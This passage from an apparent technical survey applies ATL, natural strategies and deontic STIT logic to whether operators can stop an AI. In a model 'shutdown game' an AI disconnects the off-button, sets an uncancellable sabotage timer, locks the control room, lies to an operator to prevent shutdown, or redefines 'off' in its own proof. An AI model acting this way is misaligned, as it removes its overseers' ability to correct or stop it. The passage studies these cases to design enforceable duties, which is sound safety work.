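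The STV tools, by Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues, handle hidden information by searching for uniform strategies, in which an agent chooses the same action in every state that looks the same to it. A program therefore cannot build such a strategy one state at a time. This is a different and harder problem than the one a checker for plain ATL solves, so there is little point in comparing their running times.

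### Strategies simple enough for people to follow

A model checker may report that operators can stop an AI because they have a strategy with a separate instruction for each of a million states. No one could follow it in an emergency. *Natural strategies* exclude this case. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, define one as an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule applies whenever none of the others does. For example:

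1. If the alarm is on, press.
2. Otherwise, wait.

A strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions. In a version with memory, the conditions can also describe patterns in past events, such as two alarms in a row. A formula can state that a coalition has a strategy of complexity at most k that guarantees φ. The limit applies only to the coalition, and its opponents may do anything the model allows. This suits a safety claim about a coalition of humans facing an AI, because the humans have to remember their instructions under pressure, while the AI may be able to carry out a plan of any length.

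Suppose an AI runs on one of 500 servers, and the operators can see which one before they choose a server to cut off. They can force a stop, but they need a different action for each server, so a natural strategy must have at least 500 rules. If engineers add a button that cuts off whichever server the AI is on, one rule is enough. Under ATL, the operators can force a stop with or without the button, but if strategies are limited to fewer than 500 rules, they can do so only with the button.

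A short rule may still be impossible to follow if its condition depends on something the operators cannot observe. The measure also sums the complexity of all members' strategies, so twenty people with one rule each have the same total as one person with twenty rules. A separate limit for each person would describe a control room better.

Limiting the complexity of strategies also makes some problems easier. According to *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), model checking with natural strategies needs at most polynomial space (PSPACE), even for a version of strategy logic. In *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024) added such checks to VITAMIN, an open-source tool.

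For a fixed k and agents without memory, checking time grows polynomially with the size of the model, but the number of candidate strategies grows quickly with k. With 20 possible conditions and 5 actions, there are 100 possible rules and 10 billion lists of five rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies this search as the main practical bottleneck. For an emergency procedure, people can often avoid the search by writing the rules themselves and having the computer check only those.

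### Proofs written by AI

A proof can cover a system too large for a model checker to explore, but until recently, writing one for real software took experts years. AI has greatly reduced the work involved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

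Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs build on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. For 239 such tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a particular type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

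In ATL, the central property would be ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬crash, meaning that the program never crashes, whatever its input. This property must hold on every path and does not involve anyone's ability to bring something about, so a program that ignored every shutdown command could satisfy it. A proof of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, meaning that the humans can ensure the AI is eventually off, also needs a strategy for the humans and a model of how the AI can respond.

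Proofs that a program cannot crash could still support such a claim. If an AI can send data to the program that controls its power switch, a bug in that program may give the AI an action that nobody listed, such as crashing the program. A proof that no input can crash it rules out that action.

Proof-writing AI could also help with claims about ability directly. Once somebody proposes a strategy for the humans, what remains is to prove that every path it allows reaches the goal. In the twenty shutdown games, all the operators could press at once. In each game a joint press leads to *off* whatever the AI does, so all twenty AIs stop. This argument takes two lines, whereas listing the transitions would take thousands of years. But a model checker that finishes gives a definite answer, whereas if a proof-writing AI fails to find a proof, the claim may still be true.

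Deciding what to prove is no easier when proofs take less work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but note that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the code is correct.

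A separate program checks every step of a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. For the 123 libraries, this program was the proof checker Rocq. People still have to read the statement being proved, because an AI that wrote both the statement and the proof could correctly prove that its operators can always reach a state called *off*, after defining *off* so that a copy may still be running elsewhere.

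## STIT: the logic of seeing to it that something happens

Coalition logic and ATL describe what agents could guarantee. After an incident, people usually ask what somebody did, for example who kept the AI running or who disconnected the button. STIT can express the answers, because its basic formula [i]φ means that agent i's present choice guarantees φ.

### Branching time and choice

A STIT model represents time as a tree of *moments*. The tree branches only towards the future, because the past is fixed and the future is open. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, including both past and future. Many histories may pass through one moment, and a claim about the future can be true on some of them and false on others, so STIT evaluates formulas at a moment m together with a history h that passes through m.

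Each agent's choice at m divides the histories through m into non-overlapping sets. By acting, the agent selects one of these sets, and everything else that happens determines which history within it comes about. Belnap allows a division with only one set, which describes an agent who has no choice, such as someone asleep. He also requires that no agent can choose now between histories that stay together until a later moment.

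Let m be a moment in the state *run* of the shutdown game. We can group the histories through m by which of the eight joint actions the agents perform at m. H1's choice divides these joint actions into four in which H1 presses and four in which H1 waits, and the AI's choice divides them into four in which the AI works and four in which it disconnects the button.

### Three ways to see to something

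The simplest version of [i]φ owes its name to Brian Chellas. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, give these truth conditions for a moment m and a history h:

- □φ is true if φ is true at m on every history through m.
- ◇φ is true if φ is true at m on at least one history through m.
- [i]φ is true if φ is true at m on every history that belongs to the same choice of agent i as h.

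Write X¬off for "the AI is on in the next round". For each combination of human choices, the table shows which individuals see to this:

| H1 and H2 | Next state if A works | Next state if A disconnects | Who sees to it that the AI stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| press, press | off | off | nobody |
| press, wait | run | cut | H2 |
| wait, press | run | cut | H1 |
| wait, wait | run | cut | H1 and H2, each alone |

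If H1 waits, the AI stays on no matter what the others do, so [H1]X¬off is true. If H1 presses, the AI may still stay on, but H1's choice doesn't guarantee it. The AI never sees to it that it stays on, because neither of its actions prevents a joint press.

The Chellas operator also credits agents with things that nobody could have prevented. In *cut*, every agent "sees to it" that the AI stays on, because it is certain to stay on anyway. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, avoid this by adding a second condition, that φ is false on some other history through the moment. The *deliberative* operator is therefore:

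[i]_d φ = [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ

In *run*, this makes no difference to the table, since the AI might have stopped. In *cut*, [i]_d X¬off is false for every agent.

Under the older *achievement* operator, which Belnap and Perloff introduced in 1988, i has seen to it that φ if φ holds now because of an earlier choice by i, and before that choice φ might still have failed to hold now. One round after H1 waits, H1 has in this sense seen to it that the AI is on. In the deliberative version, as Belnap and Perloff's *In the realm of agents* puts it, the moment of outcome is the moment of choice.

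The deliberative operator requires that φ could have failed, but not that the agent could have made it fail. If both humans wait, each of them sees to it that the AI stays on, although neither could have stopped it alone. Belnap points out that, in general, seeing to something doesn't imply that one could have seen to the opposite. So an investigator who finds that H1 kept the AI running shouldn't conclude that H1 could have shut it down.

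We can also distinguish between refraining from something and merely not doing it. In Belnap's analysis, to refrain from seeing to φ is to see to it that one does not see to φ. H1 refrains from keeping the AI on when H1 presses, because H1 could have kept it on by waiting. The AI doesn't refrain from keeping itself on, because it could not have guaranteed that it stayed on. An AI that has never copied itself to another network has shown restraint only if it could have copied itself.

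### Ability as a possible choice

An agent can see to φ if at least one of its choices guarantees φ, which STIT expresses as ◇[i]φ. For instance, ◇[H1]X¬off is true in *run* even on histories where H1 presses.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability cannot be a kind of possibility. A hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once shows that a hit was possible, but not that he has the ability to hit it. And if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is, whereas somebody may be able to guarantee "A or B" without being able to guarantee either. The formula ◇[i]φ meets both objections because it requires that i's guaranteeing φ be possible, not just φ. A throw that happens to hit the bullseye doesn't guarantee a hit. In *run*, the AI can guarantee "run or off" but neither one alone.

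If [i]φ and [i]ψ both hold, so does [i](φ ∧ ψ), because the agent's one choice guarantees both. But ◇[i]φ and ◇[i]ψ may rely on different choices, so an agent who can guarantee φ and can guarantee ψ may still be unable to guarantee both together, as in the example of the two data centres.

However, ◇[i]φ still counts some lucky choices as abilities. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) describes someone who must pick a card from a face-down deck. The order of the cards is already fixed, so one choice is certain to produce the queen of diamonds. The person therefore has what the paper calls the *causal* ability to pick the queen, but not the *epistemic* ability, because they don't know which card it is. The robber who doesn't know the code to the vault is in the same position.

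In STIT, an agent therefore lacks the ability to bring about an outcome that still depends on chance after the choice, as with the dart. Ignorance of facts that are already settled does not remove the ability. The operators of a dangerous AI can fail through chance or ignorance, so ◇[i]φ, which rules out only the first, is too weak for a claim about what they can do in an emergency.

Adding an operator K_i for "agent i knows that" gives two candidates for a stronger notion. K_i◇[i]φ means the agent knows that some choice guarantees φ, which is still true of the person with the cards. ◇K_i[i]φ means the agent can make a choice while knowing that it guarantees φ, which is false of that person.

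In *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, Horty and Pacuit (2017) thought that neither formula was adequate as it stood. They held that an agent has to know that a *type* of action, such as "bet heads", guarantees the result, so they added action types to the models. Duijf and colleagues prove that we can transform any such model into one without action types, where ◇K_i[i]φ expresses the same ability, so the disagreement is mainly about how to build the models.

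◇[i]φ is too strict to capture what people ordinarily mean by ability. Under this definition, a golfer who sinks 99 out of 100 short putts lacks the ability to sink one, because no stroke guarantees success. The strictness is a smaller problem in a safety claim, since a modeller can state the probability separately.

### Independence and making others act

STIT assumes that agents are independent. Take any one of the available choices for each agent at a moment, and at least one history belongs to all of them. In symbols, for agents 1 to n:

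(◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ)

An operator and an AI that compete for a single administrator session would violate this assumption. Belnap, Perloff and Xu defend it by arguing that the choices are simultaneous. They compare a choice that instantly removed another agent's options to the strange correlations of quantum mechanics, as Broersen, Herzig and Troquard report in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*.

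Independence means that [i][j]φ implies □φ whenever i and j are different agents, so one agent can make another see to φ only if φ is settled anyway.

To prove this, suppose that [i][j]φ is true at m on a history h, and let h′ be any history through m. By independence, some history h″ through m belongs to both the choice that i makes on h and the choice that j makes on h′. Since h and h″ belong to the same choice of i, [j]φ is true on h″. Since h″ and h′ belong to the same choice of j, φ is true on h′. Because h′ could be any history through m, φ is true on all of them, which is what □φ means.

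Conversely, □φ implies [i][j]φ, because anything settled is true within every choice. Balbiani and colleagues therefore point out that □ isn't needed when there are two or more agents, since [i][j]φ can replace □φ. With the deliberative operator, one agent can never see to it that another sees to anything, because φ would then be settled, and the inner operator requires that it isn't.

In *run*, for example, the AI cannot see to it that H1 keeps it running. H1 keeps the AI running by waiting, but whether the AI works or disconnects the button, H1 may still press it.

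Making the AI choose a round earlier doesn't help. Suppose its present choice guaranteed that H1 would deliberatively see to φ at the next moment, n. The AI cannot choose now between histories that stay together until n, so H1 would have to see to φ on every history through n. Then φ would be settled at n, and H1's choice would make no difference to it. An AI can guarantee a person's future behaviour only by leaving the person no alternative.

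This fits some incidents well. If an AI locks the control room in one round, H1 cannot press in the next. The AI has then seen to it that H1 doesn't press, and H1 hasn't chosen anything.

STIT describes persuasion poorly. Suppose the AI falsely tells H1 that pressing the button would endanger a patient, and H1 waits. As long as the model includes a history on which H1 presses anyway, "the AI made H1 wait" is false. The AI saw to it that H1 received the message, and H1 saw to it that the AI stayed on. A modeller could instead assume that anyone who receives the message will wait, but then H1 no longer has a choice, and the AI alone sees to it that H1 waits.

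Neither model describes an AI that raises the probability of waiting from 10 to 95 percent. The AI may therefore still have manipulated someone even if, according to a STIT formula, it didn't make them act. The AI's influence also doesn't remove H1's part in the outcome if H1 could still have pressed.

### What groups see to

A group's choice is the combination of its members' choices. For a group J, [J]φ is true if φ holds on every history where all members of J choose as they actually do. The empty group excludes no history, so [∅]φ means the same as □φ.

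Suppose H1 waits, H2 presses and the AI disconnects the button. The next state is *cut*, but no individual sees to this. H1 could have waited and the button still worked, and the AI could have disconnected it while both humans pressed. The AI and H1 together see to it, but the AI and H2 do not, because H1 might have pressed too.

The AI did not see to the disconnection by itself, even though the button would have survived if the AI had worked. In STIT, seeing to something depends on what a choice guarantees, not on what would have happened without it. STIT can still express a criticism of the AI alone. The AI could have worked and so seen to it that the button survived, and it refrained from doing so by disconnecting the button. An obligation to protect the button could therefore apply to the AI even though it cannot force *cut* alone.

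If H1 keeps the AI running by waiting, then so does every group that contains H1, even if the other members did nothing relevant. To find out who mattered, we have to look for groups that no longer guarantee the result if any member leaves.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, extend the result about two agents to any groups J and K:

[J][K]φ ↔ [J ∩ K]φ

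Here J ∩ K is the set of members the two groups share. If J consists of the AI and H1, and K consists of both humans, then J can see to it that K sees to φ exactly when H1 sees to φ. A group can thus make another group see to something only through their common members. If they have none, it can again do this only for what is settled.

### Translating coalition logic and ATL

Coalition logic's ability operator can be expressed by combining simpler STIT operators. *From Coalition Logic to STIT* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, 2006) translates ⟨C⟩φ as ◇[C]Xφ, which means it is possible that C sees to it that φ holds at the next moment. The translation also puts □ before each atomic sentence, because an atomic sentence has one truth value per state in coalition logic but in STIT may be true on some histories through a moment and false on others.

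Translating coalition logic into STIT requires time to proceed in discrete steps, so that there is a next moment, and the choices of all agents together to determine which moment that is. STIT doesn't normally make either assumption. Under both, a formula of coalition logic is satisfiable exactly when its translation is, so the translation preserves consistency and validity.

The translation needs an X after [C]. In the earlier example, an agent can take a resource, have it for one step and then lose it for good. Coalition logic can express that she can bring about a state where she has the resource but can no longer ensure that she has it in the next step. Without the X, the translation of this statement would be contradictory, because she would be seeing to something that she cannot see to at that moment. Putting the X before [C] doesn't work either, because the translation would then violate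 superadditivity.

Translating ATL into STIT requires strategies. Suppose nobody can disconnect the button, but the AI stops only if both humans press in two consecutive rounds. The humans then have a strategy for stopping it, yet ◇[H]F off is false at the start, because pressing now doesn't commit them to pressing again.

Defining what it means to see to something by a strategy is difficult, because a history may not reveal which strategy an agent is following. If both humans wait in round one and press in round two, H1 may have planned to press in round two in any case, or only if H2 had waited first. John Horty avoided the problem with a single operator, which we can write as ◇ₛ[C]. It means that C has a strategy that guarantees what follows. Broersen and colleagues use it to translate the whole of ATL:

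| Coalition logic or ATL | STIT |
|---|---|
| p (atomic) | □p |
| ⟨C⟩φ | ◇[C]Xφ |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ | ◇ₛ[C]Xφ |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ | ◇ₛ[C]Gφ |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) | ◇ₛ[C](φ U ψ) |

The φ and ψ on the right stand for the translated formulas. Before translating, Broersen and colleagues unfold the ATL model into a tree. If several joint actions lead to the same state, each gets its own copy of that state. In the shutdown game, three joint actions lead from *run* back to *run*, so the tree has three separate moments for this state. The copying doesn't change which ATL formulas are true.

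Broersen and colleagues do not think ATL can express everything STIT can. "H1 is keeping the AI on" is true on some histories through a moment and false on others, whereas an ATL formula has the same truth value on all of them. ATL can express that H1 is able to keep the AI on, but not that H1 is doing so.

*Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) evaluates STIT formulas in the structures that ATL uses. Boudou and Lorini replace histories with *traces*, which record the joint action between each state and the next. The formula [J]φ is true on a trace if φ is true on every trace that starts in the same state and in which the members of J take the same first actions. They allow a joint action to have several possible results, and prove that the same formulas are satisfiable in these structures as in branching time with discrete steps.

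A log that records only that the AI stayed in *run* doesn't show whether H1, H2 or both kept it on, because all three possibilities are compatible with the same sequence of states. Operators who want to use STIT to investigate an incident therefore have to record everyone's actions as well as the system's states.

### Which STIT questions a program can decide

How hard it is to decide whether any system could satisfy a set of STIT formulas depends mainly on whether they mention groups:

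| Version of STIT | Difficulty of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| one agent, no temporal operators | NP-complete |
| two or more individuals, no temporal operators | NEXPTIME-complete |
| two or more individuals, with "next" and "until" | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| all groups, at least three agents | undecidable |

NEXPTIME contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Balbiani and colleagues proved the results in the first two rows, Boudou and Lorini proved the result in the third row, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved the result in the last. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) develops proof procedures for individual STIT. These procedures need to consider only a single moment if the formulas contain no temporal operators.

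With three agents, each joint action is like a point in a three-dimensional grid, with one coordinate for each agent's choice. The operator for H1 and H2 together fixes their two coordinates and lets the AI's vary, so it describes movement along a line in the grid. The operators for the other two pairs describe movement in the other two directions. Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that these operators can express everything in an older logic of such grids, for which no algorithm can decide satisfiability. They also prove that no finite list of axioms in the standard format is complete for group STIT.

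Simpler formulas can restore decidability. In *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, Schwarzentruber and Semmling study formulas with almost no nesting. In one version, the formulas can deny that a group is able to see to something. In another, they can state that a group may fail to see to something. For a fixed number of agents, each version is NP-complete, but a language that allows both kinds of formula is undecidable.

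Another solution is to limit which groups the formulas can mention. In *Fixing Group STIT*, Khaitovich (2023) notes that this gives decidable logics with finitely many axioms if the collection of permitted groups is small enough. He also gives a philosophical reason for the limit, which is that not every set of agents is a collective. A shutdown policy, for example, may need to mention only the AI and the team of operators.

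Investigating an incident in a system whose possible actions are known requires only model checking, so it is possible even when satisfiability is undecidable. A program can determine who saw to what in one round of the shutdown game by comparing just eight joint actions.

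## Obligations on an AI not to interfere with human abilities

In the shutdown game, the AI can preserve the humans' option to stop it by working in every round, but it can also disconnect the button. People may therefore want to give it a duty to work. Deontic logics, which deal with duties and permissions, can express such a duty. STIT is well suited to these logics because it distinguishes what an agent's choice guarantees from what merely happens.

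### Duties derived from values

*Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996) bases duties on *dominance*, an idea from decision theory. Each history is given a number for how good it is. One choice dominates another if, whatever the other agents choose, every history it allows is at least as good as every history the other choice allows, and the reverse is not true. An agent with finitely many choices ought to see to it that φ exactly when all its undominated choices guarantee φ.

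Suppose a history of the shutdown game is worth 1 if the world stays in *run* forever, 1/2 if it ends in *off* and 0 if it ends in *cut*. The AI's present choices then compare as follows:

| H1 and H2 now | A works | A disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| press, press | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| any other choice | 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on later rounds | 0 |

In each row, every value on the left is at least as high as every value on the right, so working dominates disconnecting. The AI ought to see to everything that working guarantees, including that the button stays connected for the next round.

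The result depends on comparing the choices row by row. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) uses a simpler test that compares every history of one choice with every history of the other. Disconnecting may lead to 1/2 and working may lead to 0, so neither choice dominates by that test, and the AI has no duty to protect the button. The result also depends on the values. If *cut* were worth 1 and staying in *run* were worth 0, the AI would have a duty to disconnect the button.

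Another difficulty is that an agent may not know which of its choices is best. Horty posed three puzzles about bets on a hidden coin, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen set out to solve. We can adapt two of them to an AI that may remove one of two cables. One cable connects the shutdown button and the other is unused, but the AI doesn't know which is which. Removing the unused cable is worth 10 and removing the button's cable is worth 0.

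Suppose first that leaving both cables alone is also worth 10. Under Horty's definition, the AI has no duty to leave them alone, because removing the unused cable is just as good. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a *subjective* duty, which compares choices across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Leaving both cables alone is the only undominated choice in this comparison, so it is the AI's subjective duty.

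Now suppose that leaving the cables alone is worth only 5. Horty's definition implies that the AI ought to remove a cable, and the AI knows this. Subjectively, none of the three choices dominates another, so the AI has no duty either to gamble or to refrain. Dominance therefore doesn't rule out risking the shutdown button for a modest gain, and people who want to rule that out have to forbid it directly.

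### Duties without values

van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, provide a way to do this. At each moment, their models mark some histories as ideal for agent i, and ⊗_i φ is true if φ holds on all of them. The ideal histories have to make up complete choices, and every agent must have at least one ideal choice. The marking is the same whichever history through the moment comes about. A modeller can thus mark *work* as ideal and *disconnect* as not ideal without giving any history a number. Van Berkel and Lyon show how to turn such models into models with values while keeping the same formulas valid.

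Since every agent has an ideal choice, ⊗_i φ implies ◇[i]φ: agents have a duty only if they can fulfil it. Philosophers disagree about what this principle, "ought implies can", should require. van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten versions. Four of them give these results for the AI's duty in *run* to see to φ, where φ means that the button is still connected in the next round:

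| "Can" means | Requirement | Met in *run*? |
|---|---|---|
| possibility | ◇φ | yes |
| ability | ◇[A]φ | yes, because A can work |
| ability and opportunity | ◇[A]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | yes |
| control | ◇[A]φ ∧ ◇[A]¬φ | no, because both humans may press |

Possibility is too weak a condition for a duty, since an eclipse of the moon is possible but nobody has a duty to bring one about. Requiring ability excludes this case but still allows duties that nobody could break, such as a duty to bring about what is already settled. Requiring opportunity as well excludes those duties.

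Under the control requirement, an agent has a duty only if it can also guarantee that it breaks the duty. Van Berkel and Lyon suspect that this is too strong, and the shutdown game supports their suspicion. The AI cannot guarantee that the button ends up disconnected, so under this requirement it would have no duty to keep the button connected. An agent that can do harm only when others are careless would be free to try. For duties on an AI, "ability and opportunity" is the better requirement.

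### The duty not to interfere

The deontic logics discussed here have choice operators only for single agents and for all agents together, so we now treat the two humans as a single agent, H. The obvious way to write the duty is ⊗_A ◇[H]X off, meaning that the AI ought to see to it that H can stop the AI in the next step.

This formula never gives the AI a duty it could break. H's present choices are the same on every history through the moment, so ◇[H]X off has the same truth value on all of them. If it is true, every choice of the AI guarantees it, so the AI cannot break the duty. If it is false, no choice of the AI can make it true now, so "ought implies can" excludes the duty. Lorini (2013) explains in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* that the independence of agents means they can never lose choices because of what others choose at the same time.

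So the duty has to concern later moments:

⊗_A X◇[H]X off

This means that the AI ought to see to it that H can still stop it in the next round. If the AI works, the next state is *run*, where H can stop it, or *off*, where it has already stopped. If it disconnects the button, the next state may be *cut*, where H can't stop it. The AI can therefore fulfil the duty by working and break it by disconnecting the button. The duty also covers an AI that disconnects the button before anyone tries to press it, a case that a rule against resisting shutdown might miss.

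An AI that disconnects the button while H presses it also breaks the duty, even though the AI stops and no harm results. The AI had to *see to it* that H kept the option, and its choice didn't guarantee this.

However, the formula allows the AI to remove H's option to stop it through delayed sabotage, without ever breaking a duty. Suppose the AI can set a timer that disconnects the button one round later and that nobody can cancel. In the round after the AI sets it, H can still stop the AI, so setting the timer fulfils the duty. One round later, the AI can no longer guarantee that H keeps the option, so by "ought implies can" it has no duty to do so.

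Requiring the AI to see to it now that H *always* keeps the option doesn't help. No present choice guarantees that, because the AI could still disconnect the button later. We can instead call a state *safe* if the AI has a strategy that lets H keep the option forever, which is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off in ATL. The improved duty is:

⊗_A X safe

The states *run* and *off* are safe. Setting the timer breaks the duty because the state with the timer running is unsafe. In every safe state, the AI has a choice that guarantees the next state is also safe, so an AI that has fulfilled the duty so far can always keep fulfilling it.

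### Claims, powers and immunities

A duty of the AI towards people corresponds to a right of theirs. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several relations that lawyers had lumped together as "rights". Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, formalise his distinctions in a logic for which they give a complete set of axioms. A *claim* against someone is the other side of that person's duty. A *power* is an ability to change claims and duties. For example, the owner of a phone has a claim that others not sell it, and a power to end this claim by giving the phone away. An *immunity* is protection from someone else's power. If D stands for the duty ⊗_A X safe, the humans might have these rights:

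| Right of H | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| claim | A has to keep the next state safe | D |
| power | H can release A from this duty | ◇[H]X¬D |
| immunity | A cannot release itself | ¬◇[A]X¬D |

The power lets people dismantle a button they no longer need. The X in its formula is necessary because Rong and Ding assume that present duties, like present abilities, do not depend on what anyone now chooses. Without the immunity, the AI could cancel its duty in one round, for example by editing the instructions that impose it, and disconnect the button in the next.

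In the shutdown game, H has this immunity because H may press the button, so the AI can't guarantee that its duty ends. But the immunity gives limited protection. If H waits and the AI disconnects the button, the game moves to *cut*. The AI can't make the next state safe from there, so it has ended its duty by breaching it.

Lorini's treatment of commitments suggests a remedy. It uses atomic sentences that mark where one agent has failed another. Agent i is committed to j to bring about φ if i is not yet doing so and every history on which i never does so carries this mark from now on. The mark remains even if φ later becomes impossible. In Lorini's example, a reviewer who has promised to review conference papers discharges the commitment by reviewing them. An AI has to respect the shutdown option in every round, so this definition doesn't fit its duty. But we can use the same mark and require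 that every history on which the AI has left the safe states by its own choice carry it permanently.

Rong and Ding can also express duties that last until some event, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until repaying the loan. For an AI, the event could be its retirement. While the AI is in service, the duty should apply in every safe state:

□G((safe ∧ ¬retired) → D)

The modeller has to add this formula as a separate assumption. Rong and Ding acknowledge that their logic does not model how norms persist, so an action forbidden today may be allowed tomorrow.

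The formula for power is also limited because ◇ covers what people can physically do, not what the law recognises. *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences* (Dong and Roy, 2021) separates legal ability from legal permission. An AI with administrator rights may be forbidden to revoke an operator's access but still be able to do it. If the operator has only a claim against the AI, the revocation breaches the AI's duty but still takes effect, whereas an immunity would make it void. Engineers can give an operator this immunity in practice by making the access system reject the AI's commands to revoke access.

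### Training an agent under a duty

Most learning agents choose actions to maximise a reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use duties to constrain how an agent pursues its reward. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Once the agent adopts a policy, only chance is left to decide what happens, so a program can calculate the probability that the policy satisfies a requirement such as "avoid the hazard until you reach the goal".

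In Makarova and Abbas's logic, a duty is what holds when an agent maximises expected value, as in a probabilistic version of Horty's account. This value is separate from the reward for the agent's task and need not be written down. Testing a policy against a duty means checking whether the policy makes the required formula true. Makarova and Abbas concede that their account is circular, since duties are supposed to come from values, but people may need the formula to determine which histories deserve high value. The operator that van Berkel and Lyon define without values avoids this problem.

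The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint and then goes through the states one by one:

1. For each available action, calculate the probability of satisfying the requirement from this state.
2. Discard the actions that fall below the required probability.
3. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if this improves the policy.
4. Repeat for all states until nothing changes.

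In a test world with four states, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both of two tasks. In a six-state grid, it got stuck. For one task, it settled on a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best permitted policy had a value of 78.71. Occasional random choices helped it get unstuck. On a harder task, which required a probability of at least 0.85 of avoiding a hazard until reaching a goal, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

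Makarova and Abbas argue that without random choices, every intermediate policy satisfies the constraint. The algorithm as they describe it doesn't guarantee this, because step 2 checks the probability from the current state rather than from the start. Suppose the required probability is 1/2. From the start, a robot has a probability of 1/2 of reaching a room where it is certain to succeed, and otherwise it fails. If an action in the room brings more reward but succeeds only half the time, it passes the check, but switching to it lowers the probability of success from the start to 1/4. Recalculating the probability from the start before each switch would fix this.

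The method also treats the behavior of all other agents as chance. Humans have no choices in such a model, so it cannot express that they are still *able* to stop the agent. A designer could work around this by using an ATL model checker to find the safe states and then requiring the agent to stay in them until its task ends. The quality of the constraint would then depend on the ATL model, including its list of the AI's actions.

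### Third parties

Suppose an AI must also protect human abilities from other people, and an intruder can cut the button's cable without the AI being able to prevent it. Working then no longer guarantees that the next state is safe. By "ought implies can", the AI loses its duty altogether, including the duty not to disconnect the button, which is clearly the wrong result.

A conditional duty avoids it. If *tamper* means that somebody other than the AI interferes with the button in this round, the duty becomes:

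⊗_A(¬tamper → X safe)

The AI can fulfil this duty by working, whatever the intruder does. The duty doesn't require the AI to guard the button, for good reason. An AI that had to protect the button from everyone would have to stop even its operators from dismantling the button, and might need considerable power over people to do so. If people want an AI to guard something, they can add a separate duty that names the intruders and the means the AI may use.

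### Conflicting abilities

Almost everything an AI does removes some ability from somebody. If it books the last seat on a train, nobody else can book that seat. No AI could fulfil a duty to preserve all human abilities, so people have to choose a few to protect, such as the abilities to stop the AI, inspect its records and change its instructions.

Even a short list of obligations can cause conflicts. During a cyberattack, an AI may have to close one of two connections, one that the operators use to stop it and one that they use to inspect it. Agents may be able to do either of two things but not both, and in that case ⊗_A doesn't allow both to be obligatory. If ⊗_A φ and ⊗_A ψ are both true, so is ⊗_A(φ ∧ ψ), which requires that the AI be able to bring about φ and ψ together. The two duties are therefore incompatible in this logic, but people have to decide which one takes priority. There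 is a strong case for prioritizing shutdown, since people can usually inspect a stopped system later.

A program can find such conflicts in advance. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes an algorithm that checks whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together in a given situation. It can also work out which duties follow from a set of rules and whether a choice complies with them. In each case it produces a proof or a counterexample that people can examine. The algorithm covers only a single moment, so a modeller has to represent "the next state is safe" by an atomic sentence.

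An AI also cannot guarantee that humans keep an ability they lose by using it. In *run*, the humans have Full Control over whether the AI is on in the next round, but if they press, they lose the ability to keep it on. The AI therefore cannot guarantee that they keep Full Control, and any duty to do so needs an exception for what the humans themselves choose to give up.

### Duties without enforcement

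The most serious objection is that an agent can break its duties. The formula ⊗_A φ can be true while [A]φ is false, so in the shutdown game the humans still lack a permanent option to stop the AI, whatever duties it has.

Breaching a duty can still have consequences if somebody can respond to the breach. In an example from Dong and Roy, a driver parks without displaying a permit. The city has no claim to a fine until an officer with the necessary legal power notices the car and issues a ticket. Similarly, a breach by an AI might entitle its operators to withdraw its access or replace it. But if the AI has disconnected the only button that stops it, they may be unable to exercise their right to stop it.

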